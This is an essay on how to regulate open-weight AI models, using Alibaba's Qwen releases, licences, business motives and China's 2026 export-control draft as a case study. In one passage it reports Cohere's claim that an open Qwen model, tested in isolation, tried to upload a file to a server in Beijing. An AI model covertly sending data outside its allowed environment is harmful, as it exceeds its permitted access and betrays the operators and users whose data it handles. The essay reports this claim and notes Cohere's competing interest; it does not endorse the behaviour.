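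A developer of an open model may also sell access to it as a cloud service. It has little control over downloaded copies, but on its own service it can see signs of misuse, close accounts, repair the model for every customer and charge for all of this. For that service, it should have the same duties as the seller of a closed model, whether or not it releases the weights. China's 2023 interim measures already apply when a company offers such a service to the public in mainland China.

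The scholars' draft is less clear. A paid service would probably not count as "free and open-source AI" under Article 95, so the law would apply. Article 87 would make a service provider jointly liable if it knew that a customer was harming others and did nothing. But Article 90 removes joint liability when the foundation model is open source, even if the provider also hosts it for money. A seller could rely on Article 90 to avoid liability for misuse on its own computers. The drafters could close this gap by limiting the exemption to copies that others run.

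### Rewarding the label

An exemption gives companies a reason to call their models open. Kazeeva objects that the EU AI Act encourages developers to make "openish" systems because it does not precisely define the ones that Article 2(12) exempts. The risk is greater with the loose definition in *Open-Source AI*. That definition is adequate for describing a broad movement, but developers could meet it very easily if it were used to decide who gets legal relief.

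A strict definition would help, but it could deny relief to developers who publish a great deal and withhold one dataset for privacy reasons. Lawmakers could instead tie each form of relief to the fact that justifies it, and not to the label "open". Developers who have published full documentation would not have to send it to every downstream firm, and those who cannot see how people use a model would not have to monitor users. Developers who kept their training data secret would lose any relief that depends on outsiders being able to inspect it.

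Kazeeva also complains that the act as adopted discourages people from contributing to open-source projects based in Europe. A badly designed exemption can therefore favour half-open companies and still fail the volunteers it was meant to help.

### China's moves towards tiers

During 2026, Chinese scholars and officials gave more attention to rules that depend on what an open model can do. At a roundtable that the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court held in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers, which Cheung and Wang describe:

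- Developers of basic and general-purpose technology would file it with regulators.
- Developers of strategic and frontier technology would have to pass a security assessment and comply with export controls.
- Developers would in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would open it only within strict limits.

Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, wants a list of models that developers may not publish. It would include models whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. The part about computer systems is too broad, because any good coding model can find some weaknesses. A workable rule would have to specify how serious the weaknesses must be and how much the model must add to existing tools.

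A senior engineer at Zhipu (Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest Chinese models changes little, because few people have the computers to run them at a scale that threatens national security. This is a fair point about attacks that need thousands of copies running at once, but it is less reassuring about a weapon recipe, since one copy on rented machines could be enough to produce it.

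The Ministry of Commerce has called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restrictions on the most advanced models, and by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining tiered rules to the public. As of mid-August, the idea had not appeared in legislation.

Chen's tiers would put the heaviest duties where a mistaken release could do the most damage, which is a better basis for regulation than openness alone. But they do not settle who pays for that damage. For example, a developer could file a model correctly and still not tell the hospital in its documentation that the model confuses two drugs.

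## How the arguments fit Alibaba's release of Qwen

Alibaba has been publishing Qwen models for more than three years, long enough to test its motive, and its record mostly suggests that it publishes for profit rather than on Kantian principle.

### Which models Alibaba opened

Alibaba released its first two open models, Qwen-7B and Qwen-7B-Chat, in August 2023, each with 7 billion parameters. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, reported that Alibaba was the first of China's technology giants to release open models. Researchers could use the models for free, and so could businesses with fewer than 100 million monthly active users. Few businesses have more users than that, but Alibaba's main rivals do.

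Alibaba kept its largest models closed. Tencent Technology's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* traces two lines of Qwen models back to 2024. Alibaba published the weights of one line and offered the other, usually called Max, only through its chatbot and its API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. In 2025, according to *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*, it kept the trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max closed but opened Qwen3-VL.

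The pattern became less regular in 2026:

| Model | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, up to 397 billion parameters | Open | Apache 2.0 licence |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | Closed | Alibaba's hosted service only |
| Strongest Qwen3.6 model | Closed | API only |
| Qwen3.8-27B (August) | Open | Apache 2.0 licence |
| Qwen3.8-Max (August) | Open, text only | Alibaba's own licence |
| Qwen4-Max (November) | Closed | API and Alibaba's apps |
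| Qwen4-35B-A3B (December) | Open | Apache 2.0 licence |

The Qwen3.5 entries rely on a company blog, Codersera, though Qwen's GitHub page also lists Qwen3.5 among its open series. According to that page, Qwen3.8 is the first Max-class model Alibaba has opened. DW's *中國AI競賽再升級 阿里巴巴推出最新模型* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Max quickly became the top-ranked Chinese model for text on the comparison site Arena. Alibaba published the model's weights on 13 August.

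Three months later, Alibaba kept its next flagship closed, as Stan reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). In early December it opened a much smaller Qwen4 model with 35 billion parameters. According to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), that model is designed to run on users' own machines.

By February 2026, Qwen's open models had over a billion downloads and more than 200,000 derivative models, according to Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026). By August, the totals had passed 3 billion and 300,000, according to China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Hugging Face alone had 151,448 Qwen derivatives, compared with 82,506 of Google's models. These totals are a poor measure of use, because one company's servers can download the same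 file many times and some derivatives are probably experiments that nobody uses.

### What the licences allow and disclaim

Most of the open models in the table use the Apache License 2.0, a standard software licence. Alibaba's *Why Open Weight?* explains that anyone may use, change and pass on such a model without paying, even for profit. Users must keep the copyright notices, mark their changes and include the licence, but they need not publish what they build.

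The licence also protects Alibaba, which supplies the model "as is", gives no warranty, and accepts no liability for damages unless the law or a written agreement requires it. These terms bind only those who accept the licence, so a patient injured by a hospital's version of Qwen could still sue Alibaba if the law allowed it. Because the hospital has accepted the licence, it would find it harder to recover a share of the compensation from Alibaba, even if the fault was in the original weights.

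Qwen3.8-Max has stricter terms. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, anyone whose use exceeds 100 million monthly active users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. A company that sells access to the model, or a coding assistant built on it, needs a separate licence once its revenue passes $50 million a year. Zhou (2026), in *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了*, notes that companies may still use the model internally without this licence. Zhou also reports that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, earned only about $7.7 million in 2025, so the licence requirement is aimed at big cloud companies.

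A licence with this clause would not meet the Open Source Definition, which does not allow restrictions on particular kinds of business, but it would meet the looser definition in the report that Fu co-drafted. The reported limits concern money and credit, unlike the risk-based limits on use that Alibaba suggested in 2025. Apache 2.0 has no limits on use.

### Why a cloud company gives models away

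Alibaba's stated reasons for releasing Qwen resemble the arguments of Fu's group. In *Why Open Weight?*, the company writes that few small organisations can afford to train a model with more than 100 billion parameters, so it bears the cost and lets them build on the result. It also says that outsiders can inspect open models for weaknesses, and that companies can adapt them on their own machines without sending sensitive data to a supplier.

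The claim about inspection has some support. Stan reports that in October 2026 the AI company Cohere tested an open Qwen model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, in an isolated environment and said the model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing. Cohere competes with Alibaba, so its finding needs checking, but anyone with the weights can try to repeat the test.

Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, gave a more commercial explanation in Dubai in February 2026. He said companies that only develop models struggle to earn money from open ones. Alibaba also rents out computers, so it earns money when people train and run their models on them.

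Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 companies download a Qwen model. The 950 that run it on their own machines or a rival's cloud pay Alibaba nothing and cost it almost nothing. The other 50 each rent 200,000 yuan of computing a year from Alibaba, which brings in 10 million yuan. Alibaba reports that its cloud revenue grew 34% in the September quarter of 2025, but this figure does not show how much of the growth came from free models.

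This business is vulnerable because rival cloud companies can also download Qwen and sell access to it. This matters most for the largest models, because few customers can run them themselves. The chipmaker NVIDIA writes that Qwen3.8-Max needs data-centre-scale computing. According to ifeng's *开源AI“免费午餐”结束？* (2026), before August 2026 Alibaba charged developers who ran its models on its own cloud and mostly let others run them for free. The new licence lets Alibaba ask for a share when another company hosts them.

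Alibaba gives a different reason for keeping models closed. It says it offers its most capable models only through its own tools and API so that it can watch for misuse and respond quickly. This is a good argument, but Alibaba did not follow it in August, when it published the weights of the strongest model it had.

Safety may still have influenced the decision on Qwen4-Max. Alibaba said it had removed training data that would improve the model's ability to attack computer systems, and had added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Profit explains more of Alibaba's release record, since it accounts for the closed flagships, the free small models and the licence on Qwen3.8-Max. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) also considers business the most likely reason Alibaba kept its strongest Qwen3.6 model closed.

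Alibaba therefore seems to publish a model when it expects to gain by doing so. The public may benefit just as much, but it cannot count on the next flagship being open.

### Where Alibaba's interest lies

Some of the rules under discussion would save Alibaba money or reduce its risk. The most valuable would be an exemption from liability for developers of open models, like the one in the Chinese scholars' draft law. Alibaba cannot check what each of Qwen's more than 300,000 derivatives does, and a single serious accident could lead to a very large claim.

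Relief from paperwork is worth less to Alibaba. Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, notes that the licence is what matters under the EU AI Act. The Apache-licensed models have a good chance of qualifying as free and open-source, but Qwen3.8-Max is doubtful because of its revenue limit.

Qwen3.8-Max may also be too large to qualify for the EU exemption. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a short piece of text). Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion parameters at a time, so it would cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 17.5 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a recent large model. Qwen4-35B-A3B uses about 3 billion at a time and would cross it only after more than 550 trillion tokens. The exemption therefore helps Alibaba mainly with its smaller models.

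Compulsory safety tests before release would cost Alibaba money. They might also help it compete with smaller rivals, which would find the same tests harder to afford.

A rule that moved duties from developers to deployers would help Alibaba only partly, because Alibaba is both. It would have fewer duties for the Qwen weights it publishes but more for the Qwen app, which had more than 100 million monthly users in early 2026. Alibaba also hosts models for cloud customers, and its duties as a host would depend on whether the rule counted hosts as deployers. Lawmakers could also require model-sharing platforms such as ModelScope, which Alibaba co-founded, to check what people upload.

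Such a rule could even bring Alibaba business. A small company that found the new duties too difficult might stop running Qwen itself and pay Alibaba for a hosted version that already met them.

None of this makes Fu's arguments wrong. Fu's remark that open-source AI gives small businesses a platform is true whoever makes it, because any business can download an Apache-licensed Qwen model and use it for free. The group's argument that scale is only one way to improve a model rests on DeepSeek's results, which are unrelated to Alibaba's interests. Sharing safety knowledge, which Fu and co-authors argued for in 2024, would if anything take Alibaba some effort.

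The conflict of interest matters more where readers have to rely on the drafters' judgement. The group's third proposal depends heavily on self-governance, which means trusting companies such as Alibaba to find and deal with their own risks. Two of the eight drafters work for Alibaba, and the group surveyed users through ModelScope. The group needs to show that self-governance works, as a disinterested author would.

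Fu has not publicly endorsed an exemption, so there is no such position for the conflict to have influenced. But AliResearch is not detached from Alibaba's business, since it publishes the company's product news as well as Fu's policy work. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang Yiyi, 2026) cites AliResearch's WeChat account for Alibaba's plan to open-source Qwen3.8-27B.

### The export controls of autumn 2026

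In summer 2026, the commerce ministry talked with Alibaba and other firms about foreign access to the most advanced models. ChinaTechNews' *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the talks covered both open and closed models, and that any limits might apply only to future models. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable models inside China.

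The government chose something closer to registration. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The public could comment until 15 November. Until the revised list takes effect, companies must register before transferring a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there.

Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the tests for large models. The draft restricts a model if it meets any one of these conditions:

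- Its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The draft also restricts models of any size trained on what Chinese law calls "important data", and bans the export of those trained on "core data".

Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max both have 2.4 trillion parameters, so both pass the second test. But the draft leaves out technology that is already public, and Rong concludes that the open version of Qwen3.8-Max escapes. For other cases, the commerce ministry's spokesperson explained which ways of supplying a model abroad would count as exports. For Alibaba's two flagships, the answers work out as follows:

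| What Alibaba does | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Leaves the published Qwen3.8-Max weights online | Outside the controls |
| Sells Qwen4-Max abroad through an API or app | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the Qwen4-Max weights | Inside, with a nearly automatic licence |
| Runs Qwen4-Max on its own cloud abroad | Inside, but may get an automatic licence |
| Installs Qwen4-Max in a foreign customer's data centre | Inside, with an ordinary licence |

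The draft is therefore strictest about giving the model to one foreign customer and more relaxed about giving it to everyone, including that customer. This makes little sense if the only aim is to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands, but the spokesperson said the government also wanted to support open-source innovation, so it makes more sense as a compromise.

Companies helped to shape the draft. The spokesperson said that officials had listened to the main firms. A lawyer involved told Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, that the text reflected many of the firms' concerns (*谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*). Neither statement reveals what Alibaba asked for or mentions Fu.

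The controls do not appear to have stopped open releases so far. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) adds that neither company immediately replied to Reuters. The rules alone are thus a weak explanation for why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, though uncertainty about their final version may have made the company more cautious.

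The main change is that the government now learns about a listed model's release while it can still prevent it. Officials could later make the automatic licence slower or refuse it for some models without a new law on open source.

However, the registration form mainly covers who is exporting the technology, who will receive it, in which country, for what use and at what price. The ministry's list of these main items does not include the results of any test for dangerous abilities, so registration is not a safety test. A company that publishes weights for anyone to download also cannot name the recipients or their uses, and the price is zero.
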